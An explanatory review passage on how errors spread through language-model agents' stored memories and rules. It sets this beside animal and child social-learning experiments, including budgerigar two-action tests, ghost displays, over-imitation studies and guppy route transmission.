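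To look for this pattern, the team flagged a rule as faulty if agents succeeded at least five percentage points more often without it than with it. In most of six settings, they flagged a larger share of the rules with a flagged parent than of the other rules, and the largest gap was 55 percentage points. This comparison is observational. An agent might retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, and new rules written from those tasks would then look faulty too. The flag also doesn't show what is wrong with a rule, so a rule and its descendant may have failed for different reasons.

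A controlled test used 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone apps. GPT-5.5 wrote matched pairs of reusable instructions, one correct and one wrong. Agents completed about seven tasks (23%) with no instructions, twelve (40%) with correct ones and six (20%) with wrong ones. The content of the instructions therefore seems to matter. But agents completed only about one fewer task with wrong instructions than with none, so they may have used the correct instructions and largely ignored the wrong ones. The test did not follow the agents long enough to see whether one wrong instruction led to another.

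"Anti-Persistence" in the paper's subtitle refers to a memory design, not a finding that errors fade. The agent keeps its past runs, writes fresh advice for a task when that seems useful, and discards the advice afterwards. The team tested this design with three models on household tasks, online shopping and elementary science. After ten rounds of practice, each agent attempted separate test tasks with its memory frozen. Average success with this design was 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for an agent that stored only runs, 49.0% for one that stored only rules and 49.3% for one that stored both.

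In a closer comparison, agents wrote advice in the same way but either stored or discarded it. Discarding worked better in all four settings. The difference was largest for Llama-4-Scout on household tasks, where the success rate was 54.7% with discarding and 26.7% with storing. It was smallest for Qwen3-Coder-Next on the same tasks, at 96.0% with discarding and 92.7% with storing.

Error reproduction may explain part of this difference, but stored rules can do harm in other ways. In a separate shopping test, the team gave the Anti-Persistence agent a fixed set of rules that GPT-5.5 had approved, and success fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. Reproduced errors are unlikely to explain the drop, because the set was fixed and screened by a stronger model. Zhao and colleagues found that written lessons can distract an agent from its task, which would lower success even if the lessons were correct.

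An experimenter could extend the invoice example to test reproduction directly. After the July run, the experimenter would delete the faulty June record and have the agent write a rule from its July run. In August, the agent would see only this rule. A second series would start from the correct June record. If agents in the first series left out invoices ending in 4 more often in August than agents in the second, the error would have persisted without the record that introduced it. In a third series, the agent would see the July run itself in August instead of a rule. The findings of Zhao and colleagues suggest the error might be more likely to persist that way.

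### Looking for an error's origin after the fact

Often the only evidence of what went wrong is the log of the failed run. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. A language model read each log and identified the earliest error whose consequences reached the final failure. Most of these runs did not involve records of earlier tasks, but tracing a failure to its source is the same problem within a single run.

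In the 88 runs from one collection, the error typically appeared 18% of the way through. People had already marked a decisive mistake in each run, and the model chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. The model looked for the first relevant error, while the people looked for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. A log records only what happened, so it can't show whether correcting a step would have prevented the failure.

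A log can still show the order of events and what information an agent had. In 68 of the 95 runs, something contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on the contradiction in only seven. A log can also rule out a supposed cause. In 25 runs of one system, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the test program then printed a final answer that no agent wrote. Human labelers blamed other agents for 21 of these failures.

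If a later run closely resembles a stored record, this suggests that the agent copied the record but doesn't prove it. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026), a robot-control agent failed in 93 of 510 test episodes. In 41 of the failures, at least a quarter of the positions it moved to were within a centimetre of stored ones. It had probably reused them, but 27 of these 41 failures were on tasks with a single layout, where the right positions might be close to the stored ones anyway. On a nut-tightening task, the agent's successful runs matched stored positions as closely as its failures did, so reuse alone doesn't explain why it failed.

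Failures also vary from run to run. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) therefore attributes a coding agent's failure to memory only if memory visibly shaped the decision or edit that failed. Manual inspection found 115 such cases. This standard excludes many coincidences, but it relies on a reader's judgement about what the agent would have done without the memory.

Rerunning the agent can test whether a record caused an error. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) calls a record "decision-critical" if changing or removing it changes the agent's proposed action while everything else stays the same. An experimenter could restore a failed run to just before the suspected error and repeat the next decision many times, half with the original record and half with only its suspected mistake corrected. If the error appeared mainly with the original record, the record would be a cause of it. The experimenter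 doesn't have to carry out the proposed action, so the test is possible even when the original run sent an email or made a payment that nobody can undo.

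## Birds, chimpanzees and children: separating copying from other effects of a demonstrator

An experimenter can rerun a language-model agent with one detail of its records changed. Psychologists cannot do this with animals, so they show different demonstrations to different individuals and compare the groups. They have been refining these comparisons since the 1960s, partly because the early results were hard to repeat.

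### From puzzle boxes to the two-action test

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike tested whether cats, dogs, chickens and monkeys could learn an act by watching it, and found no evidence that they could. Galef (2015), in *Laboratory studies of imitation/field studies of tradition*, describes how later researchers used his method. They let some animals watch a demonstrator earn a reward, then measured whether these animals learned the act faster than animals that hadn't watched a demonstrator. This is the presence comparison, Y(*d*) against Y(0). It fell out of favour because researchers couldn't exclude other explanations for faster learning, such as the demonstrator drawing the observers' attention to the apparatus.

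In the two-action test, the animal version of the two-option test, some observers see one action performed on an object and others see a different action on the same object. The method goes back to a 1965 experiment by Dawson and Foss. Five budgerigars each watched a trained bird remove a flat cover from a food cup by edging it off with the beak, lifting it off with the beak or dislodging it with a foot. Each observer then used the method it had seen. If the birds had chosen at random among three equally likely methods, the chance of all five matching their demonstrators would have been 1 in 243.

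Galef, Manzig and Field (1986), in *Imitation learning in budgerigars*, failed to reproduce this at first and found several ambiguities in the original procedure. When they removed the ambiguities, observers tended to use their demonstrator's method, but only the first two or three times they took off the cover, and the effect was only marginally significant. The researchers concluded that the effect was too fragile to be useful for studying imitation. At least two other attempts to replicate it failed.

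*Budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus) Copy Virtual Demonstrators in a Two-Action Test* (Mottley and Heyes, 2003) reports that the budgerigars used as demonstrators in the 1986 experiment varied considerably in how they removed the cover, and that the experimenters could do little about it. This was part of the problem, because a content comparison needs *d*₁ and *d*₂ to be reliably different, which is hard to arrange with live birds but easy with a scripted bot.

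### Two stoppers and two directions

Heyes and Saggerson (2002), in *Testing for imitative and nonimitative social learning in the budgerigar*, got a clearer result with a different task. Their food box had two holes in its lid, one plugged by a blue stopper and the other by a black one. A bird could pull a stopper up or push it down into the box. The experimenters divided 28 young observers into four groups, each of which saw a different combination of colour and direction. Each bird watched ten sessions of up to ten removals, and after each of the last seven sessions it had 15 minutes with both stoppers. Removing either stopper in either direction earned it 15 seconds of feeding.

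Suppose a bird has watched its demonstrator pull up the blue stopper. It can then do one of four things:

| | Removes the blue stopper | Removes the black stopper |
|---|---|---|
| Pulls it up | Matches object and direction | Matches direction only |
| Pushes it down | Matches object only | Matches neither |

The second stopper controls for attraction to an object. With only one stopper, the experimenter can't tell how strongly the demonstration drew the bird to it, because the bird has no other to choose. With two, the experimenter can measure that attraction by which stopper the bird chooses, separately from the direction in which the bird moves it. Attraction to the blue stopper also can't explain why a bird pulls up the black one.

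Twenty-five of the birds removed a stopper at least once. Those that had seen pulling pulled more often than those that had seen pushing (P = 0.016), both with the demonstrator's stopper and with the other one. The demonstrator's choice of stopper had no clear effect on which one the observers removed. It did affect which one they approached in the first five minutes of a test when each colour stayed in the same place, but not when the experimenters moved the stoppers at random. The birds had evidently identified the demonstrator's stopper by its position, or by position and colour together, but not by colour alone. The GoalCycle3D team proposed moving the spheres for much the same reason.

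The birds tended to match their demonstrator's direction early in testing. In the first removal after which each bird ate, 11 birds moved the stopper in their demonstrator's direction and four moved it in the opposite direction. Heyes and Saggerson report a P value of 0.035 from an approximate one-tailed test. The exact probability of 11 or more matches out of 15 is 0.059 if both directions are equally likely, so the first removals are only suggestive. The difference over the first three tests is better evidence because the birds made about 24 removals each. Too few birds responded in later tests to show whether the effect continued.

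The effect lasted much longer than the one in 1986, but the birds didn't need to remember a direction for days, because each bird saw a fresh set of demonstrations about two minutes before every test. Food may also have helped maintain the effect, since a bird that started by pulling earned food that way and may have kept pulling for that reason. The demonstration would still have set the direction, just as a correct first lap probably determined the direction of later laps in the 1,000 GoalCycle3D trials.

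The birds may have copied the stopper's movement rather than the demonstrator's. A bird could learn that food appears when the stopper goes up, then move it up in whatever way works. Psychologists call this emulation, and reserve "imitation" for copying the demonstrator's movement. Some experiments with pigeons and quail avoid this ambiguity by using a treadle, which moves the same way whether a bird pecks it or steps on it. But birds that live in groups learn that a pecking bird means food, so an observer that sees another bird peck the treadle could come to treat the treadle as a signal for food and peck it. This explanation doesn't apply to the stoppers, because the birds used their beaks in both directions.

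A difference between two groups also doesn't show which group changed. Observers of pulling might have copied what they saw while observers of pushing did what they would have done anyway. To find out, Mottley and Heyes added a control group that saw a bird feeding from the hole but never saw it remove a stopper. They used video demonstrators, so every demonstration within a group was identical. In their first experiment, with nine observers, the birds that saw pulling again pulled more often than those that saw pushing. The control group fell in between and did not differ reliably from either, so three birds per group were too few to show which action the observers had copied.

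A baseline without a demonstrator matters most when animals can easily find the solutions alone. In *Faithful replication of foraging techniques along cultural transmission chains*, Horner, Whiten and colleagues (2006) tested some chimpanzees and children without a demonstrator, and some discovered one of the two methods unaided.

Galef has a broader objection to two-action tests. Budgerigars can already pull and push things with their beaks, so the test shows that seeing an act makes it more likely, not that an animal can learn a new act by watching. He recalls a researcher named Teleki, who spent months watching wild chimpanzees fish for termites with thin probes. When Teleki tried it himself, he took weeks to catch any. A test that uses familiar movements can't reveal that watching may not be enough to learn a new skill, even for a human. GoalCycle3D is a mixed case because the agent could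 already walk to any sphere, but the order was new to it.

### Ghost displays

In a ghost display, the apparatus moves with no visible demonstrator. For example, the experimenter may pull a door open with a fishing line, so that an animal sees the door slide aside and food appear. The ball that Zentall imagined rolling through a hole in a duck pen would be another ghost display. Researchers have used the method since the 1970s.

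Removing the expert altogether takes away everything at once. A ghost display removes the actor and leaves the effects of its actions, so the learner can still find out what moves, which way it goes and what happens next. Other displays take away different parts of the demonstration:

| What the observer gets | Live demonstrator | Video | Ghost display | Ghost display with a companion | No demonstration |
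|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight of the door moving and uncovering food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sight of another animal's actions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Company | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |

In 2008 Lydia Hopper, Andrew Whiten and colleagues published an experiment with 40 chimpanzees in Texas and 40 children aged three and four in Scotland. To reach a reward inside a box, participants had to slide a door, which moved left or right with equal ease. According to the University of St Andrews' *Chimpanzees and children* (2008), some participants watched a companion operate the door, while others saw it move by itself, with or without another individual present.

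Both species matched the direction of the ghost door on their first trial, but only the children kept matching it. With a live model of their own species, both matched on at least 99% of trials. The first trials show that the door's movement alone could influence which way a chimpanzee pushed. The later trials are harder to interpret because pushing in either direction earned the same reward, so a chimpanzee may have remembered the ghost door's direction but had no reason to keep to it. Chimpanzees with a live model had no such reason either, yet they kept to the direction they had seen, so the live model must have added something, which could have been the sight of the action, the presence of another individual or both.

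A video helps to separate these because it shows the action without a demonstrator present. Hopper, Lambeth and Schapiro (2012), in *An Evaluation of the Efficacy of Video Displays for Use With Chimpanzees*, filmed a chimpanzee pushing the same kind of door to the left, then flipped the film to show a push to the right, so the two demonstrations were exact mirror images. Of 24 chimpanzees that watched alone, 20 opened the door, and 13 of these matched the film with their first push. In the earlier live-model group, all eight had opened it and seven had matched the model with their first push. Only six of 12 chimpanzees that saw no demonstration opened it.

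Seven matches out of eight are unlikely by chance (about 3.5%), while 13 out of 20 are not (about 13%). This does not show that live models work better, because the two groups did not differ significantly. Over all their pushes, the chimpanzees that saw the film matched it 65% of the time.

In *Dissecting the mechanisms of squirrel monkey (Saimiri boliviensis) social learning*, Hopper, Holmes and colleagues (2013) used a smaller version of the box. In each of two social groups, they trained one monkey to push the door in a particular direction. Fourteen of the 21 other monkeys opened it, and those in the group whose trained monkey pushed right pushed right more often than those in the other group. The experimenters then tested eight monkeys that had never seen the box. They placed each one alone with it and moved the door 20 times with a fishing line. None of these monkeys opened the door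 in the next ten minutes.

All eight squirrel monkeys that saw a ghost display failed, but this may be because they do badly alone rather than because they need to see an actor. Without any demonstration, seven of 13 monkeys in a group opened the door, as did four of 14 that lived in pairs. If a monkey with a ghost display had the same 4-in-14 chance as one in a pair, all eight would fail about 7% of the time. The difference between the two conditions was not significant. The ghost group also had only ten minutes, whereas the social groups had ten sessions of 20 minutes each.

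Hopper, Holmes and colleagues point out that isolation may have discouraged the monkeys. They tentatively conclude that company encouraged the monkeys to try the door, while the door's movement taught them which way to push it. This explanation is odd because it relies on the same kind of information that failed to help the ghost group. They recommend testing it with a ghost display while a companion is present. *Evidence for Emulation in Chimpanzees in Social Settings* (2010) makes a similar point about chimpanzees and adds that a ghost display also removes information about the demonstrator's goal.

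Other monkeys have learned from ghost displays, which have no actor. In *Macaque monkeys learn by observation in the ghost display condition* (2019), macaques learned by observing a computer's choices. The experimenters linked these choices to the monkey's own rewards, and they suggest that earlier experiments failed because this link was unclear. *The Ghosts in the Computer* reports that children as young as 17 months can learn from ghost displays. It also raises the possibility that viewers attribute the movement to an unseen agent, so removing the actor from view may not remove it from the child's interpretation.

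### Useless actions on opaque and clear boxes

The ghost and stopper experiments used demonstrations that worked, but Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, included steps in the demonstration that did nothing. They tested 12 young chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Uganda and 16 children aged three and four in Scotland.

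A person knocked the bolt on top of a box, removed it and poked a stick into the hole beneath, where it only hit a barrier. The person then opened a door at the front, put the stick in and pulled out a reward. The box was either opaque, which hid the barrier, or clear, which let observers see that the first part was useless. Each animal or child watched three demonstrations before its first attempt, and later did the same with the other box.

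The table gives the share of stick insertions that went into the useless top hole. The figures are medians.

| Group | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Six chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Six chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Eight children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Eight children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless step when they couldn't see inside the box and mostly skipped it when they could. Those that started with the clear box still skipped the step when the box was opaque, apparently because they had learned how it worked. The children copied the useless step in every condition, a tendency psychologists call over-imitation.

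Horner and Whiten checked that the chimpanzees could have understood the barrier. In a separate test with two rakes, the chimpanzees 80% of the time chose the one that would touch the food, and in another they avoided food behind a clear barrier 75% of the time. The box also included a two-action test, because its front door could be either lifted or slid. Chimpanzees that had seen the door lifted used lifting far more often than those that had seen it slid (medians of 96% and 33%), and for the children the figures were 100% and 0%. The chimpanzees were therefore copying some of what they saw, even though they left out the useless part.

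Copying a useless step can be reasonable when the box is opaque. An observer that can't see the mechanism can't tell which steps matter, and copying all of them is a safe way to get the reward. The GoalCycle3D agent kept copying even though the penalties gave it evidence that its expert was wrong, which made its situation closer to that of an observer with the clear box.

However, a useless poke is a mild wrong demonstration. It takes only a few seconds and still ends in a reward, so the child has much less reason to reject it than an agent has to reject a penalised route, or than a fish has to reject a route that takes extra effort. Other wrong demonstrations visibly fail. In Horner and Whiten (2007), *Learning From Others’ Mistakes?*, some chimpanzees and children saw a demonstrator both fail and succeed at getting a reward out of a tube with a trap. They learned no faster than those that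 saw only successes.

### Why children copy what they don't need

Later studies have found over-imitation in both children and adults. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) describes it as robust across cultures and reports that chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans drop steps they recognise as irrelevant. The evidence that all humans tend to over-imitate is less complete than this suggests. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, point out that all the non-Western populations in earlier studies had a history of close contact with Western cultures, so they ran the experiment with hunter-gatherers and farmers in the Congo Basin.

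The review *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* (2023) notes another gap in these studies, which count useless steps but pay little attention to whether people reproduce the movement or only its result. A child who pokes the top hole with a different grip may be copying where the stick goes rather than how the adult moved it.

One explanation is that a child who sees an adult repeatedly poke the top hole on purpose may wrongly decide that the poking must do something. Horner and Whiten doubt this, because other research has found that children of this age can predict which parts of a device matter and can ignore irrelevant steps. But they gave the rake and barrier tests only to the chimpanzees, so they did not directly check that these children understood the box. Even a child who understands barriers might suspect a hidden mechanism if an adult seems sure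 of what to do.

Children may instead treat the demonstration as a convention for how the game is played. In a pilot study, they told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were eager to show how well they could do it. For the main experiment, she therefore told them to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room, and they still copied. Afterwards they typically put the bolt and door back before calling her, which hid the evidence of their copying. This makes it unlikely that they copied only to please someone who was watching. It doesn't rule out a convention, since people often follow rules when nobody is watching.

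The demonstrator's apparent intention seems to matter too. Horner and Whiten describe an earlier experiment in which three-year-olds left out useless actions after the demonstrator said "Oops", though those children had also seen only one demonstration instead of three. A convention or a mistaken belief about causes could explain the difference, because an accident is neither a rule of the game nor a necessary step. An experimenter could help separate these explanations if they asked children to get the sticker as fast as possible and then asked which steps the box requires. A child with a mistaken belief should keep the useless step and call it necessary, while a child following a convention might drop it to go faster.

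Children may also copy out of affiliation, to be like the model or to be liked. If this were the main reason, they should copy a kind model more than an unkind one. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied prosocial and antisocial models equally at first, and preferred the prosocial model only once they knew that the task had several solutions. Affiliation may therefore influence which method a child chooses when it has a choice, but it doesn't readily explain why the child initially copied the useless step.

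Differences in the procedure also complicate the comparison between the species. Both watched a human, so only the children had a model of their own species. This may have mattered, because the chimpanzees in the sliding-door experiment copied other chimpanzees very closely. The experimenter left the room only for the children's attempts, but that should have made the children less likely to copy, so it can't explain why they copied more.

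### Controls that artificial-agent studies could borrow

Every removal in the stopper test earned the same food, so a bird's own rewards never favoured its demonstrator's direction. The GoalCycle3D team made rewards equal in this way for only two routes. They could do so for all 24 loops of a five-sphere game by giving the agent a point for each new sphere it entered, in any order. Whichever loop the expert showed, the agent's rewards would then give it no reason to prefer or abandon that loop. A chance match would be as unlikely as with a wrong demonstration, but no penalties would discourage an agent that copies selectively.

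The budgerigars watched from behind a grill and acted afterwards, whereas the GoalCycle3D agent watched and acted at the same time. Heyes and Saggerson also wiped the box and replaced the demonstrator's stoppers before each test, in case observers followed traces the demonstrator had left on them. Artificial experts can leave traces too, such as the tables that the hidden expert built in Craftax.

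Mottley and Heyes's control birds saw a demonstrator succeed but did not see how. The closest equivalent in the tests of the GoalCycle3D agent is the randomly acting partner in the anti-expert study, which was present but gave no useful information. However, Shah and colleagues mainly reported the agent's scores with this partner, not the routes the agent took.

A ghost display for the sphere game could light up the spheres one after another in the rewarded order, with no expert present. If the agent then followed that order, it would have learned it from the effects alone. If it ignored the lights, the result would mean little unless its training had included them, because an agent that has learned only from a moving partner may not treat lights as information.

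In the animal experiments, the people scoring an animal's behaviour often didn't know which demonstration it had seen. One such scorer watched six randomly chosen chimpanzees from Horner and Whiten's experiment and correctly identified whether each had seen the demonstrator lift or slide the door. Guessing would get all six right once in 64 attempts. Readers of the GoalCycle3D plots see the bot's wrong route and the agent's route together, which makes it easy to find a resemblance. If the agent had kept nothing from the demonstration, a scorer who saw only what it did after the bot had left would correctly name the demonstrated loop in one episode out of 24.

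## Guppies that kept a costly route after the trained fish were removed

Guppies are small freshwater fish that swim in loose groups called shoals, and a newcomer can find food by following fish that know the way. Two biologists, Laland and Williams, used this habit in an experiment. They had trained fish demonstrate a poor route to food, then removed them all.

### Replacing the founders one at a time

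Laland and Williams began in 1997 with two equally long and complex routes to food, one through a red hole and the other through a green one (described in *From fish to fashion*, Laland, Atton and Webster, 2011). Untrained guppies swam for five days with guppies trained to take one of the routes. When tested alone, the untrained fish tended to take the route their demonstrators had taken. This kind of learning can be quick. In *Who follows whom?* (1998), guppies learned to prefer a route or feeding site after following a shoal on just three trials.

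In *Social transmission of maladaptive information in the guppy* (Laland and Williams, 1998), small groups of founder fish learned to reach a feeder, some by a short route and others by a longer one that took more energy. The experimenters then replaced the founders with untrained fish, at a rate of one a day for a week according to Kendal, Coolen and Laland in *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*. Three days after the last founder was removed, groups whose founders had learned the long route still often took it, although the short one was open to them.

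Biologists usually call this design a transmission chain. In *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, Whiten and Rutz (2025) use that name only for experiments in which each learner becomes the model for the next. They call it a "replacement" design when group members are replaced gradually. A newcomer may then follow founders, earlier newcomers or both, so some of the fish that remain after the last founder leaves may have learned directly from founders.

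A later experiment shows how long it takes to replace every fish that has swum with a founder. Stanley, Kendal and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of group size, rate of turnover and disruption to demonstration*, kept guppies in groups of four and replaced one at the end of each day, starting with the founders and then removing whichever fish had been there longest. The last founder left after day 4. Three of the four fish on day 5 had swum with a founder, and that number fell by one each day until it reached zero on day 8. Likewise, some of the fish in the long-route groups three days after the last founder left may have learned from a founder directly.

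Stanley and colleagues chose a different task because guppies can learn a maze route without help. Their fish had to swim straight up a tube barely wider than their bodies. Untrained guppies almost never did this unless they had seen another fish do it. Nine groups started with trained founders, and five started with founders that had experienced the tube without food. After the last founder was removed, the groups that had started with trained fish still reached the food sooner (P = 0.044). In a companion experiment with platyfish, larger shoals kept the habit longer, but only because replacing one fish a day changes a large shoal more slowly.

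The objection about mazes matters less for the long route. A guppy learning alone can find a feeder, but its experience should lead it to the short route.

### What the solitary fish add

Laland and Williams tested this by letting some guppies forage alone. These fish learned to take the short route significantly faster than untrained fish that shoaled with long-route founders. In potential-outcomes notation, the solitary fish supply Y(0), and the groups with long-route and short-route founders supply Y(*d*₁) and Y(*d*₂).

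Each comparison makes up for a weakness in the other. Fish in both kinds of group had company and the same two routes, so the difference between the groups shows that the founders' training mattered. But, as with the budgerigars that saw pulling or pushing, it can't show which group the demonstrations changed. The comparison with solitary fish suggests that the long-route founders delayed newcomers in learning the short route. Independent discovery can't easily explain that delay, since it favours the short route.

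The solitary fish are an imperfect baseline because they lacked company as well as a demonstration. A guppy in a shoal might explore less, whichever route the shoal takes. But guppies are reluctant to forage alone, which should have slowed the solitary fish. A baseline of shoals with untrained founders, like those Stanley and colleagues used, would remove the difference in company.

The long route was also a mildly wrong demonstration, because it took extra energy but still led to food. Like the wrong loops in the sphere game that gain a point per lap, it gave a newcomer a reason besides copying to keep taking it.

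### A route each fish knows, or a shoal that keeps together

The groups' choices do not show what individual fish had learned. Guppies that lose sight of their shoal are easier prey, so a fish may stay with the others on a route it would not choose alone.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the long route uses two more units of energy than the short one, and that leaving the shoal carries a risk equivalent to losing five. If the others go the long way, a fish that knows the short route would save two units by taking it but face a risk equivalent to five, so it should stay with the shoal. If all the fish switched together, each would save two units without leaving the shoal. The long route can therefore persist even if every fish knows a better one. A newcomer faces the same choice on its first day, so the habit could outlast the founders without any fish preferring the long route.

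On this account, the founders still caused the groups' behaviour, because different founders would have produced a different habit, but the presence of other fish keeps the habit going. After the founders were removed, each guppy group still contained fish that used the route. The GoalCycle3D agent that recalled a wrong route had no companions left to follow, so it must have kept the route in its own memory.

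Testing each fish alone can help separate the possibilities:

| What a fish from a long-route group has learned | With the shoal | Alone, on its first trial |
|---|---|---|
| To follow others, but neither route | Long route | Chooses like an untrained fish |
| The long route only | Long route | Long route |
| Both routes, but it stays with the shoal | Long route | Short route |

In *Inhibition of optimal behavior by social transmission in the guppy* (2002), Bates and Chappell found that guppies also followed the long route in a group, but showed a significant tendency to take the short one when tested alone. Bates and Chappell conclude that social learning had not stopped the fish from learning the better route, and that staying with the shoal may have been worth the extra energy.

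This result changes how to interpret the slower learning that Laland and Williams reported. If experimenters judge learning by the route a fish takes in a shoal, they can't tell a fish that hasn't learned the short route from one that knows it but won't leave its companions. Psychologists distinguish learning from performance for this reason.

Kendal and colleagues also explain the long-route habit by the danger of leaving the shoal, but in their account the danger makes it risky for a fish to learn the short route. In Bates and Chappell's account, the fish learns the short route but doesn't use it. The first solo trial is the best way to distinguish the two accounts, because a fish that already knows the short route should take it at once, while one that doesn't has to find it first.

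A short-route choice on that trial needs to be compared with a baseline from untrained guppies. An untrained guppy might pick the short route because it is easier to notice, in which case a fish that had learned neither route would look like one that knew both. Fish that tend to take the short route may also have some memory of the long one. If 70% of fish from long-route groups took the short route when tested alone, compared with 90% from short-route groups, the founders would have had a lasting effect on individual fish.

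Other experiments show that guppies can act against what they have learned. In a 2004 study by Kendal and colleagues, guppies learned by experience that one coloured feeder held food and another did not. They then watched a shoal feed at the feeder that had always been empty for them. When both feeders were in view of the shoal, the guppies ignored the demonstration and used the feeder where they had found food. When reaching that feeder meant swimming behind an opaque barrier, out of sight of the shoal, they used the other one. Guppies that had not seen the demonstration also avoided the barrier but took longer to go to the open feeder, so the demonstration had an effect beyond the guppies' general reluctance to leave the shoal.

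Testing a guppy alone removes the shoal's influence but also its safety, and a frightened fish might choose differently from a calm one or not swim at all. When Stanley and colleagues tested individual guppies on the feeding tube, they put three untrained fish behind a transparent screen to reduce stress. The same arrangement would work for the two-route test, provided the screen was equally visible from both routes. The test fish would have company but could not learn a route from the untrained fish or follow them.

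Other experiments suggest that fish can learn a route by following others and later use it without them. The fish in the 1997 experiment kept using their demonstrators' route when tested alone, though neither route had an advantage that would give them a reason to switch. In the wild, French grunts swim each day between resting places on a reef and feeding grounds. Helfman and Schultz moved some grunts to a new site, where, according to Laland and colleagues, they needed to follow the residents only twice before they could make the journey with all the residents gone. The experimenters moved other grunts to sites from which they had already removed the residents. These fish kept to routes and headings like those they would have used at home, according to Brown and Webster's *Fishy culture in a changing world* (2025).

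A wrong demonstration may also slow learning when there is no shoal to stay with. Before each trial, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, showed 50 female guppies a video of another guppy taking food from under a blue or a black disc. About 25 seconds after the video ended, each fish chose between the two discs, only one of which it could move. Some fish always saw the right colour demonstrated, and others always saw the wrong one.

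Among the fish that learned the task, ordinary guppies shown the wrong colour needed 1.8 times as many trials as those shown the right one. Guppies whose ancestors had survived a predator in each of three generations showed no clear difference. The team had predicted the reverse, because theory suggests that animals in danger should rely more on others.

The figure of 1.8 leaves out the fish that failed to learn the task. All 11 ordinary guppies shown the wrong colour learned it, but four of the 13 shown the right colour did not. Counting those four as slow learners would narrow the gap. The video also had no significant effect on the first choice, when a fish had no other information. The experiment is suggestive, but it does not show that a lone guppy will keep making a bad choice because it saw another fish make it.

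### A faster escape without the demonstrated route

*Social learning of a novel avoidance task in the guppy* (Brown and Laland, 2002) used an artificial predator instead of a feeder. Untrained female guppies had to escape it by one of two routes. Some were with demonstrators that had learned to use a particular route, and others were with sham demonstrators that lacked this training.

With trained demonstrators present, untrained fish overwhelmingly took the demonstrated route and escaped faster than fish with sham demonstrators. After the demonstrators were removed, they used both routes equally but still escaped faster than the control fish.

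Sham demonstrators control for the effect of company, and because they swim and react, they avoid the problems of an inactive companion. But they are poor guides, which could still matter because a shoal that hesitates may slow down a fish that would have left sooner alone.

The lasting gain in speed shows that the fish had learned something, but they need not have remembered the route. A fish may have learned to flee from the predator at once, or that a barrier has a way through. It may also have become less easily panicked after several successful escapes. Each of these would help equally on either route. The demonstrators would have contributed indirectly, by giving the fish early practice at escaping, and the fish would have learned the rest from their own experience.

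An experimenter would conclude that the fish had retained what their demonstrators showed them after recording only escape times, but that they had retained nothing after recording only routes.

The even split between routes doesn't prove that no fish remembered. If a share *p* of the fish recall the demonstrated route and the rest choose at random, the proportion taking it is

½ × (1 + *p*).

If one fish in five remembered, 60% would take the demonstrated route. An experimenter would need about 200 independent choices to have an 80% chance of telling 60% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level. Fish that escape together don't choose independently, so the experiment would need even more fish. The result is therefore better evidence against strong retention than against weak retention.

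Brown and Laland interpret the change as "social release", meaning that animals conform while demonstrators are present and are free to try alternatives once the demonstrators leave. This would help explain how new habits spread among animals that tend to copy the majority. The interpretation also fits the long-route groups, where a newcomer always joined fish already using the route and so was never released.

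The results were less clear-cut in zebrafish. In *Social learning of escape routes in zebrafish*, Lindeyer and Reader (2010) used a moving net with two equally distant escape routes. Observers of trained fish escaped faster and favoured the demonstrated route, and both effects lasted after the demonstrators were removed. When observers then served as demonstrators for new fish, over three generations, escape times stayed short but the preference for the original route slowly disappeared.

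A small loss at each step is enough to produce this pattern. If *p* is 0.6 in every generation, 80% of the first observers take the original route. The next generation learns from a less consistent group, so the share falls to ½ × (1 + 0.6²), or 68%, and then to about 61%. Nothing restores the preference, because the other route works just as well. Speed can recover in each generation, because every fish practises by escaping, whichever route it takes.
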